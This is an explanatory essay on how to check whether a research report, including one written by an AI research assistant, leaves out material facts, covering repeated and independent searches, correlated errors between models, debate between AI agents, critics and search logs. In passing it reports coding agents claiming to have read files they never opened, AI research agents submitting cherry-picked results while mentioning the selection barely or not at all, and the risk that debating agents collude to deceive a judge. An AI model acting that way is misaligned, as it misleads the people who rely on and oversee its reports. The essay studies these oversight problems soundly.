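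Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009), in *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule*, proposed using such estimates to decide when to stop searching. In their example, reviewers had found 42 of an estimated 49 articles. An estimate like this is a good reason to continue but a weaker reason to stop, because searches that tend to miss the same articles lead to a low estimate of how many are missing.

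### Running the same model twice

The easiest way to get a second searcher is to run the same AI research assistant again. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same question about cybersecurity ten times. They compared the names of companies, hacker groups, products and the like in each pair of reports. Typically, only 12% of the names that appeared in either report appeared in both. For cited web pages, the figure was just over 1%. New names were still appearing at a steady rate in the tenth report.

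A typical report cited 79 pages, so two reports shared only one or two pages. From that overlap, the capture–recapture formula would estimate that there were thousands of pages the agent might have cited. Many of these would be different pages supporting the same point. The test covered only one agent and one question, but other agents also vary a lot between runs. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) compared deep research tools from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that even the most consistent tool changed about 70% of its references between runs.

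A second run is therefore an easy way to expose gaps. In the experiment on Microsoft and Alphabet, for instance, if the Anthropic agent's resilience report left out credit ratings, a second run would probably have included them.

Agreement between runs is harder to interpret. The OpenAI agent in that experiment never mentioned credit ratings, so running it more times would have made its reports look reliable without adding the missing information. Even when runs differ, their mistakes are not necessarily independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. Thirty answers from one model typically carried about as much information as 1.1 independent estimates, because all thirty tended to be wrong in the same direction. Thirty answers from different models carried about as much as 1.65 independent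 estimates.

### Different models that make the same mistakes

A buyer could instead use a model from another company, though this helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random from the wrong answers. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using better models may therefore not make the checks more independent.

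Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of *r*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected from independent judges. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 91% of the time.

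The size of the correlation depends on the task and the models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The average correlation between errors was 0.24 for different models, but 0.36 to 0.39 for two copies of a model that differed only in the random starting point of their training. This supports choosing a different model as the second searcher. But in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had a correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

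These experiments measured wrong answers, and the correlation for missed documents could be higher or lower. If it were 0.39, two models that each find 80 of 100 relevant documents would together find about 90, instead of the 96 expected from independent searches. About 70 documents would be found by both, so the capture–recapture formula would estimate a total of about 91. The buyer would conclude that one or two documents were missing when about ten were.

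Some evidence suggests that models share blind spots when they screen studies. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) traces their mistakes to recurring causes, including ambiguous key terms and abstracts that lack necessary information. Missing information in abstracts also explains why pairs of human reviewers rejected the 11 publications in the review described by Affengruber and colleagues. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026) found that models agreed closely with one another but only modestly with human reviewers. Part of the agreement between models is trivial, since most papers in a search are irrelevant and easy to reject.

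### Pooling the results instead of voting

Correlated errors do the most damage when models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but someone who doesn't know the law can't tell which one. A searcher who finds a lawsuit, however, can show the buyer the complaint, so the buyer should look at everything that any searcher found, even if all the others missed it.

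Adding a second searcher also brings in more irrelevant material. *SciLitBench* (2026) tested two groups of models on screening papers and kept a paper if enough models in either group voted for it. This caught every relevant paper in the test, but only 27.5% of the papers it kept were relevant. People still had about 90% less to read than if they had screened everything. Letting recall fall by 2 to 5 percentage points raised the share of kept papers that were relevant to more than 40%.

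### Twelve Cochrane reviews in two days

The most ambitious attempt to repeat human reviews with AI is otto-SR, a system that screens studies, extracts their data and assesses their risk of bias. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2025 and was later revised, reports a test on 32,357 search results from five reviews. Otto-SR found 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers, and both rejected about 98% of the irrelevant ones. Otto-SR also extracted data more accurately (93.1% compared with 79.7%).

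The developers then used otto-SR to reproduce and update the main analyses of 12 Cochrane reviews, which involved 146,276 search results. In a May 2026 conference abstract, Cao says this took two days and estimates that it would traditionally take about 12 work-years. Otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review.

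The additional studies changed some conclusions. In two reviews, an effect became statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a result at least as strong. In one review, an effect lost its significance. Cao's abstract attributes these results to otto-SR alone. According to the revised paper's abstract, two people checked every discrepancy, and the new analyses used the checked data. The two-day figure may therefore exclude a good deal of human work.

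Otto-SR updated the reviews as well as reproducing them, so some of the 50 additional studies, out of 114 in total, appeared after the original searches and weren't missed. Both abstracts give only the combined total. The original reviewers found every available study if all 50 were new, 72% (64 of 89) if half were new, and only 56% (64 of 114) if none were. The three changes in significance may also be due to trials published after the original searches. An outdated review and an incomplete one cause the same problem for someone who needs a current answer, but an estimate of how often human reviewers overlook studies should include only those available at the time of the original searches.

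Otto-SR is also closer to a second screener than a second searcher. It automates the work that follows the database search, so it can't recover a study the search missed.

### Chatbots that have to search for themselves

General chatbots do much worse when they have to find the studies. *Performance of large language models for ophthalmic literature retrieval* (Paris, Kleinig and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots by asking them to retrieve every publication on the topics of five completed reviews, most of which were about rare eye conditions. ChatGPT's deep research mode had the highest average recall, at 41%, and Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest, at 16%. Almost everything the chatbots returned was relevant, but none of them found an eligible study that the human searchers had missed.

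Sollini, Pini and colleagues (2025), in *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, tested two chatbots against their own review of a prostate cancer treatment, which included 18 studies. In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 13 of them and ChatGPT found 9, with no wrong entries. The researchers had spent about 50 hours on the search and selection, while the chatbots took half an hour or less.

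Both tests used short, simple prompts and models that are no longer the newest, but the type of task seems to matter more than the age of the model. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, Looareesuwan, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) gave models the search results to screen, with instructions to keep a study whenever the abstract left doubt. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are older than the chatbots in the eye study, kept 90% to 100% of the eligible studies. A chatbot that returns a short list of relevant papers has in effect not been told to keep doubtful studies, and it may not have retrieved most of the candidates.

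A chatbot is a poor way to check whether a careful search was complete. If it returns ten studies and the report already cites all ten, the buyer has learned little about whether the report missed others.

### Whether cheap AI removes the asymmetry

One could argue that AI makes the omission asymmetry unimportant because it can repeat the research cheaply. In *MExAS*, a model read entire collections for an average of $29. A buyer about to spend millions on a pump maker can afford to have ten models read the whole data room.

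This argument is largely right about the work required, at least for closed collections. Reading everything is still more work than checking twenty citations, but the difference hardly matters if both take little effort. The argument also holds whenever the second searcher finds something, because the buyer can check it without trusting the searcher.

A second search that finds nothing should reassure the buyer only to the extent that the second searcher can find what the first one missed. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that the report omits a material lawsuit, and each searcher normally finds 80% of such lawsuits. If their misses are independent, a second search that finds nothing reduces the chance of an omission to about 8%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, the second searcher has only about a 49% chance of finding a lawsuit that the first one missed, and the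 chance of an omission falls only to 18%. If the second searcher has exactly the same blind spots as the first, the chance of an omission stays at 30%.

The buyer must also trust that the second searcher did the work. The GPT agents in *MExAS* rarely warned that their searches were incomplete, and coding agents often claimed to have read files they never opened. Hiring a third searcher to check the second raises the same questions.

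Some of this trust can come from how the buyer sets up the search. The second searcher shouldn't see the first report, which could steer it towards the same sources. The two searchers should also differ in more than their model, because two assistants that use the same search engine will both miss a page the engine doesn't index. One could start from court records and the other from news stories about the pump's valve, much as the hand search in *Diabetic Medicine* made up for bad indexing.

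The buyer can then compare the results. If the first report lists four lawsuits and the second searcher independently finds three of them, the second searcher's recall is roughly 75% on lawsuits that the first searcher could also find. The patent suit may be harder to find, and the buyer can't measure the second searcher's recall on lawsuits that nobody has found yet.

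## Rewarding an opponent for finding omissions

A second searcher who gets the same fee whatever they find has little reason to look hard. The buyer could instead pay an opponent only for showing that the pump report leaves out something material. The buyer doesn't need to know where to look, because the opponent has to produce the overlooked document.

### How a debate about a report works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. Applied to the pump report, a debate would go like this:

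1. The buyer asks both agents whether the report leaves out anything material.
2. Each agent commits to an answer. The author answers no, and the opponent answers that the report omits a patent suit.
3. They take turns making short statements. The opponent shows the page of the complaint that demands $30 million. The author replies that the company is insured, and the opponent shows the clause in the policy that excludes patent claims.
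4. The buyer decides which agent gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses.

The agents can read the whole source collection, but the buyer sees only the passages they reveal. Irving and colleagues warn that this works only if the agents can't fake those passages. The buyer should therefore get the complaint from the court, not from the opponent.

In theory, the opponent's reply makes completeness checkable. The report passes if the judge would still accept it after hearing any one possible objection. The judge doesn't have to consider every objection, because a perfect opponent would raise one that succeeds if any existed. Longer debates can settle harder questions. Suppose the report says that 212 of the company's 900 contracts let the customer cancel after a sale, and the opponent says 260. No single contract proves either total. But if each side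 also gives a count for each half of the contracts, they must disagree about at least one half. They can keep dividing the disputed half, and after at most ten divisions they disagree about one contract, which the buyer can read. Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers.

They also ran a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the picture, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, six in total. The judge was an image classifier that named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the right digit won 88.9% of the time. Most of the successful lies were claims that another digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was because the agents could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit,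 so the honest agent couldn't show an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. An author who claims that a report is complete has a similar problem, since no document shows that the other documents don't matter.

### When rivals bring out the facts

Economists had already studied whether people with something to gain will reveal what a decision-maker needs to know. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information, provided they can back it with evidence. They found that it depends on the parties and on the person deciding:

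- If the decision-maker is well informed and sophisticated, competition may be unnecessary, because a single party's silence can already count against it.
- If the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough.
- If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for the decision-maker to be informed or sophisticated.

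Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the main condition as a requirement that somebody wants the truth known, whatever it is. The seller of the pump maker and a bank paid only if the sale goes ahead would both prefer that the buyer not hear about the lawsuit, so adding the bank's advice to the seller's doesn't help. A rival bidder might not help either, since it could find the lawsuit, keep quiet and let the buyer overpay. An opponent who earns a fee for each material omission it finds does want the buyer to know. Vaccari (2023) adds that the parties must be well informed and that the consequences of misreporting must be severe enough to deter it.

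Even opposed parties may withhold evidence if disclosing it is costly. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, model parties who can hide evidence but not falsify it, and who sometimes have none. A party who withholds evidence to avoid the cost leaves the decision-maker with a less favorable opinion of its case than the evidence justifies. But it expects evidence from others to move that opinion towards the truth on average, so it has less reason to pay for disclosure. Each party therefore discloses less when the others disclose more. Adding a party, even one on the opposite side, can reduce the others' disclosure so much that the decision-maker ends up worse off, despite the new party's own evidence. If hiding evidence is costly instead, for instance because of later penalties, additional parties encourage disclosure.

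### What an opponent's silence shows

An opponent's silence would prove the report complete if the opponent were perfect, but in practice it shows only that an opponent with that access, skill, effort and reward raised no objection. Suppose, as in the previous section, that the buyer initially sees a 30% chance that the report omits a material lawsuit, and that the buyer would dismiss any false objection. The figures below are invented.

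| Opponent | Can reach the complaint | Finds it if it is within reach | Reports it if found | Chance of an omission after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and well paid | 90% | 80% | 95% | 12% |
| Can read only the data room | 30% | 80% | 95% | 25% |
| Makes little effort | 90% | 30% | 95% | 24% |
| Gains if the sale goes ahead | 90% | 80% | 20% | 27% |

The buyer would learn almost nothing from the last three opponents' failure to find omissions, although each might write an equally confident letter saying they found none.

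The buyer also needs some basis for these percentages. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) argue in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that passing a check counts as evidence only if the check had a known chance of exposing a fault. If a conference schedule must meet 50 requirements and an organizer checks one at random, a faulty schedule has at least a 1 in 50 chance of failing. An opponent's search doesn't guarantee any such minimum, but the buyer could estimate the chance of catching an omission by deleting known material facts from copies of the report and counting how many the opponent notices are missing. The estimate would apply only to omissions like the deleted ones.

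### Critics that find missing content

An early test of AI critics used this kind of planted fault. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained OpenAI models to critique short summaries. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one example, a summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it should have mentioned the setting was a video game.

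Human reviewers then looked for as many faults as they could, and some of them saw eight critiques by the model. Those with the critiques found about 50% more faults. Most of the model's critiques were about missing content, and the number of faults reviewers found also rose most in that category. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately made hard to detect. Reviewers found it 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

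These results look more encouraging than those of the later medical test, but the tasks differed. A critic can nearly always name something a summary leaves out, and most of the additional faults in the 2022 test were minor. The judges in the medical test had to notice one particular missing fact and avoid flagging complete notes. Even with help, the reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws, in texts of at most a few thousand words.

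Saunders and colleagues also found that a model could sometimes rate a summary as flawed without writing a critique that explained the flaw. They saw no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. An opponent with this problem might give the pump report a low score but not earn the fee, because the buyer pays only for a document.

### When one adviser controls the evidence

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate between people. The debaters had read a story and argued over the answer to a question about it, while the judge saw only the passages of the story that they quoted. The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time and the judge can ask questions.

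Judges were less accurate with a lone adviser than with two debaters. According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's summary of the results, many of the mistakes with a lone adviser arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The judge could question the adviser, but not about a passage the judge didn't know existed. In a debate, the other side could quote that passage. The buyer of the pump maker is in the same position as a judge with a lone adviser when a single assistant both chooses the sources and answers questions about them.

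Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the benefit of debate shrinks when judges can read the story themselves, which suggests that debaters help partly by finding evidence and not only by improving the judge's reasoning. This is promising for finding omissions, because a buyer who needs an opponent to check a report usually hasn't read the sources. But the researchers knew the correct answer to every question in these experiments, and they didn't ask the debaters whether a long report was complete.

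### The judge has to check the critic

Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler kind of debate on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One AI model proposed a solution, and a second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison without a critic, the judge saw only the solution and the first model's defense of it.

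The critic helped in three of the five model pairs. The table shows how many points it added to the judge's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking in a reviewed set of correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checks, no critic | Judge checks, with critic |
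|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judges also checked less when they had a critic, and summarized its opinion instead of testing it. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these two causes from general differences in ability. The first pair's gain fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

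In the three successful pairs, the critic mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, for example by giving an input on which a program failed. Like an overlooked complaint, such an input can be checked by anyone once somebody has found it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference, so the buyer could get most of the benefit from a single independent critic. Rebuttals may matter more for omissions, because the author and opponent can disagree about whether a missing fact is material, while a program either works or fails.

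*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) also found that the judge's ability matters. On three of four sets of questions, more capable models did better as judges but not as debaters. A buyer with a limited budget may therefore benefit from spending some of it on a more capable judge.

### Too many objections

An opponent who earns a fee for every omission could list 500 documents that the report doesn't mention, including trivial ones such as an office lease or a press release. At three minutes each, the buyer would need 25 hours to go through them, and might stop before reaching an important lawsuit. The report's author can also obscure a good objection with a long reply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes experiments in which debaters defended wrong answers with long, complicated arguments that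 the honest side couldn't rebut briefly.

One remedy is to cap the number of objections. Irving and colleagues limit the number of statements, and in one of their games each debater could reveal only one pixel of a photograph. A debater could win by revealing a pixel that the other had described falsely, so declining to reveal one amounted to conceding the claim. If the buyer allows three objections, the opponent has to choose the best ones. An opponent who raises only one has probably found nothing else worth raising, but one who uses all three may have found more. In that case, the buyer should have the author correct the report and then allow another round. Another round is also necessary if showing one flaw is enough to win, as in the rules Irving and colleagues propose, because the opponent then has no reason to mention the others.

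Another remedy is a fine for trivial objections. Suppose the opponent earns *R* for an objection that the buyer upholds and pays *F* for one that the buyer rejects. If the opponent expects to succeed with probability *p*, objecting pays when *pR* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F*/(*R* + *F*).

If the reward is $10,000 and the fine is $1,000, an opponent gains on average by raising any objection with more than a one-in-eleven chance of success. If the fine is also $10,000, the chance must be better than one in two. An opponent who thinks there is a 40% chance that the buyer will consider the patent suit to be material would then not mention it. The fine is a cost of disclosure like those in the model by Kartik and colleagues, so hiring more opponents wouldn't necessarily get the suit disclosed.

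The buyer should also want to hear some objections that will probably fail. If paying a lawyer to read one costs $200 and an overlooked lawsuit could cost $3 million, even an objection with a 1% chance of revealing such a suit is worth reading. This favors a small fine combined with a cap. The reward should rise with the amount at stake, because an opponent limited to three objections and paid a flat fee will choose the ones most likely to succeed, which may not be the most serious.

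A program could also rank the objections. In the 2022 test, Saunders and colleagues showed reviewers the critiques in order of how helpful the model predicted they would be. This saves time, but it adds another way to miss the lawsuit, because the model may rank the objection that mentions it too low for reviewers to read.

### Disputes about what is material

The opponent can prove that a complaint exists, but the buyer still has to decide whether it matters. Debate can help by narrowing the dispute. In the example above, the dispute moved from whether the suit was important to whether the insurance covered it, which the buyer could settle by reading one clause. If the buyer doesn't understand the clause, the opponent may have to explain it in smaller steps. Irving and colleagues worry about judges who already believe the wrong answer, since people tend to accept arguments for what they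 believe. They suggest using several judges, or finding out which questions people judge well.

People can disagree about which conflicts in the evidence matter, even when they read the same documents and follow the same instructions. In a small trial round reported in *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), two people read the evidence for and against 20 claims and used written instructions to decide which claims had evidence too mixed to support a verdict either way. One picked three claims and the other picked two, with none in common. When judgments vary like this, an opponent can't predict which objections will earn a reward and may leave out the difficult ones.

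### Opponents who share the author's blind spots or interests

Irving and colleagues planned to train debaters by self-play, in which a model argues against a copy of itself. When the task is finding omissions, the copy may share the author's blind spots, so the opponent should differ from the author as much as a second searcher should. A reward can make an opponent search longer, but it can't help the opponent find a complaint in a database it can't open.

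The opponent might also cooperate with the author. Engels and colleagues assumed that debaters would argue in earnest, and warned that advanced agents might collaborate to deceive the judge. Human advisers could also collaborate. An author could leave out a lawsuit on purpose, let the opponent find it, and share the fee. Making the author pay whatever the opponent earns removes this gain, because together they receive nothing extra. But an author who pays for every omission has a reason to put everything into the report, so the buyer would again have to read trivial details. The rule also can't prevent a deal outside the debate, such as one in which the opponent hopes to get future work from the author.

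### Judges who overrule their own evidence

Even when an honest opponent produces the right document, the judge may ignore it. Xu gave AI judges claims together with evidence that people had already collected, so no one had to search for it. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. Despite this qualification, a panel of three models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 96%.

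Xu tested four newer models on 150 claims labeled in the dataset as having conflicting evidence. The models chose one side for 21% to 48% of the claims, even though the instructions discouraged this and included three examples. With neutral instructions, the range was 59% to 64%.

In another version, each model first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with the list available. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose one side for 27 of the conflicting claims, and in 18 of these cases its own list contained evidence against the verdict. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5 in 23 of 33 cases. The other two models had lower proportions, 27 of 58 and 13 of 37. These counts depend on the dataset's labels, which Xu did not confirm independently, and some of the opposing evidence may have been weak. But a judge that behaves this way could acknowledge the patent complaint and still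 call the pump report complete.

Making the list first helped somewhat. GPT-5.6 Terra chose one side for 27 of the 150 claims with a list, compared with 44 without one. But with a list, it also wrongly answered "conflicting" for 20 of 100 claims with one-sided evidence, up from 9 without one.

A majority vote can hide a correct dissent. In 13 of the 27 cases where the panel of three wrongly chose a side, one member had declined to choose. When Xu changed the rule so that a single vote for "conflicting" was enough, the share of conflicting claims the panel recognized rose from 77% to 89%, but its accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%. The equivalent for the buyer would be to read every objection that at least one judge upholds.

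## Search logs, fixed collections and proofs that nothing was skipped

A second searcher and an opponent both start from a finished report. The buyer of the pump maker can also ask for more, such as a record of how the author searched. This makes it easy to find some omissions that leave no trace in the text.

### What systematic reviewers hand over

PRISMA, a widely used set of reporting guidelines for systematic reviews, calls for the number of documents left after each stage, ideally in a flow diagram. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* quotes a review that found 1,333 records, screened 1,092 after removing duplicates, read 34 in full and included six. A reader can see that the reviewers rejected 1,058 records without reading the full text, but can't tell whether any of those records were important.

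The guidelines therefore also ask authors to list the studies they excluded that seem to qualify, with a reason for each. If the pump report had listed the patent complaint as excluded because it "names a different company", a buyer who knew that this company was a subsidiary would have spotted the mistake at once.

| Record | Omissions it can expose | Omissions it can't expose |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | Nobody searched for lawsuits, or a search term had a typing error | The complaint uses words that neither the author nor the reader thought of |
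| Number of documents left after each stage | An unusually large share dropped out at one stage | The complaint was among them |
| Rejected documents, with reasons | The author saw the complaint and wrongly rejected it | The search never returned the complaint |
| Pages opened and text read | The author cited the complaint without opening it | The author read the $30 million claim and overlooked its importance |

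### Errors in published searches

A search strategy is the exact combination of terms that someone typed into a database. Librarians can check one with PRESS, a checklist for reviewing searches. The PRESS questions include whether the concepts are too narrow and whether the operator NOT has excluded something by mistake, according to *What editors, reviewers, researchers and librarians need to know*. *PRISMA-S*, an extension of PRISMA for literature searches, asks authors to describe any such review.

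Published searches often contain errors. *Errors in search strategies used in systematic reviews* (Salvador-Oliván, Marco-Cuenca and Arquero-Avilés, 2019) examined 137 reviews that gave a complete search of PubMed, a medical database. Of these searches, 92.7% had errors, and 78.1% had an error that could make them miss relevant studies. More than half lacked a synonym, and almost half lacked other forms of a word. An earlier study found errors in 90.5% of searches in Cochrane reviews, which have stricter standards.

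These figures don't show how many studies the reviews missed, because a search that lacks a synonym can still find every relevant article if each one contains another of the search terms. The researchers also looked for missing terms in PubMed's vocabulary, which lists standard terms and their synonyms. The same check on the STAIRS searches would not have revealed that engineers called one device the "wire warp".

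Readers can't check a search that a review doesn't report. Salvador-Oliván and colleagues had to leave out another 205 reviews because they gave too little detail about their PubMed searches. *Changing patterns in reporting and sharing of review data in systematic reviews* (Nguyen, Kanukula and colleagues, 2022) looked at 300 reviews from 2020. Only 27% gave the full search for every database, 22% cited at least one article they had excluded, and two of the 300 shared a list of everything they had screened. Most (82%) cited a reporting guideline such as PRISMA, but those reviews were not clearly more complete than the others.

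Even a published search can be hard to repeat. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (2026), Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues had two information specialists rerun the searches from ten well-documented reviews. For about half of the 43 searches whose original result count was known, the new count differed by more than 10%.

Hamilton and colleagues also recalculated each review's first combined result. After they resolved the discrepancies, none of the ten results changed direction or gained or lost statistical significance. But they worked from the articles that the original reviewers had included or cited as excluded, so the test doesn't show whether studies missing from the original searches would have changed the results.

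### Logs of AI agents

An AI research assistant can produce a much fuller record with almost no extra effort, because software can log every query, result and page. In *MExAS*, Zhang and colleagues used such logs to measure how much of each collection reached the model.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, used logs to find where an agent lost the document it needed. The agent had to identify the scientific paper described in each of 540 questions. They instructed it to search with the whole question in one version and with short keywords in the other.

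| What happened | Whole question | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| The agent named the right paper | 96 | 133 |
| Wrong answer, paper never appeared in the results | 333 | 64 |
| Wrong answer, paper appeared but the agent didn't look inside it | 67 | 277 |
| Wrong answer, agent tried to look inside the paper | 44 | 66 |

Accuracy rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%, even though keywords solved most of the retrieval problem, according to the log. The agent instead missed the right paper at the screening stage. Even when that paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent never looked inside it 47% of the time.

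Li and Zhao then tried to fix this by making the agent look inside at least one unread paper after each search. The agent made 27% more of these checks, but the number of questions on which it reached the right paper rose only from 191 to 199. Its total number of correct answers didn't change, because it gained 60 and lost 60.

They could sort the failures this way only because they knew the right answers. A buyer with the same log would see that the assistant passed over 39 search results, but would have to open them to find out whether one was the patent complaint.

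The buyer also has to consider what the assistant didn't search for. *SearchAuditor* (2026) has an AI model read an agent's log and look for a "search coverage gap", where the agent never searched for or inspected a key piece of evidence. But the model is told in its instructions that the run failed, which is what the buyer is trying to find out.

### Who keeps the log

An agent's own description of its work is a poor substitute for a log. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a case in which AI research agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed they knew about it.

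Separate software should therefore keep the log. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a system that stores every tool call and the complete text sent to the model before each step, and hides the logging software from the agent. A less detailed log can record that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the data it got back. *Auditable Agents* (2026) calls such an action covered but not recoverable. A log entry that reads "Searched court records" is of little use to the buyer without the company names that the assistant entered.

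Logs can also be wrong by accident. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 public records of agents doing airline customer-service tasks. In 68% of them, the grading program had replayed the correct solution and saved its own actions in the list of the agent's actions. In 58 records, the list showed the complete correct sequence even though the agent had used no tools.

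### How an account of the process affects AI overseers

Few buyers would read a long log themselves, so they might give an AI overseer the report and a description of how the author produced it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such descriptions affect the overseer's decision. Five models used customer reviews to judge restaurant recommendations that had to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service. Every wrong recommendation failed one criterion, and one of the reviews always revealed this.

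The recommendations came with anything from no description to an eight-step account, which included a claim that the criterion in question had been double-checked. This claim was false for wrong recommendations, but the overseers still rejected 100% of wrong recommendations with the longest description, compared with 99.3% of those without one.

But the overseers also rejected more correct recommendations. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant they were about, the share rejected rose from 39% to 60%. Qwen3-Next's rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose by only 8 and 11 percentage points. When each review named the restaurant, Qwen3-Next rejected 65% instead of 96%, so part of the problem was that the models couldn't match the evidence to the recommendation.

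Chen and colleagues note that they didn't test concealed errors. This matters for omissions because an overseer that reads "I checked all relevant court records" can't see the missing complaint. The study gives no reason to think that a detailed account would help the overseer notice the omission, but it does suggest that the buyer might get more false objections.

### Registers that fix what should exist

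Logs and search strategies record only what the author did, but a register kept by someone else can show what the author should have found. For example, a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever the results. Researchers can then compare the FDA's files with the medical journals.

For 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2002, the FDA had records of 74 trials. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, the agency judged 38 of them positive, and journals published all but one of these. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the results of 23 trials remained unpublished.

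*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants, using 30 trials. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials but only 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), up from 11% of negative trials for the older drugs. Requirements to register trials became stricter in the meantime, but the comparison can't show that the stricter rules caused the improvement.

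Five of the eight remaining negative trials tested one drug, vilazodone. The FDA's files contained seven vilazodone trials, but only the two positive ones, with 877 participants, appeared in journals. The five negative ones had 2,050 participants. Someone who searched only journals would have missed all five, and so would a second person searching the same journals.

The company had numbered the five unpublished trials 244 to 248. If journals had published all of them except 246, a reader might have noticed the gap and asked about it, but with all five missing there was no gap to see. A gap also doesn't prove that something was left out. The trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, had numbers such as 304, 306, 308 and 309, and the missing numbers may belong to studies of a different kind. If the pump maker's data room held nine numbered letters from a patent lawyer except for number 6, that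 would be a reason to ask about it, but the lawyer might have skipped the number by mistake.

A register can be incomplete too. Turner and colleagues list no public registry number for any of the five unpublished vilazodone trials, so a search of the public registry might not have revealed them. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains that the law now requires certain American trials to be registered within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and their results to be reported within a year of the primary completion date. But *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the more than 500,000 studies in the public registry fall outside these requirements.

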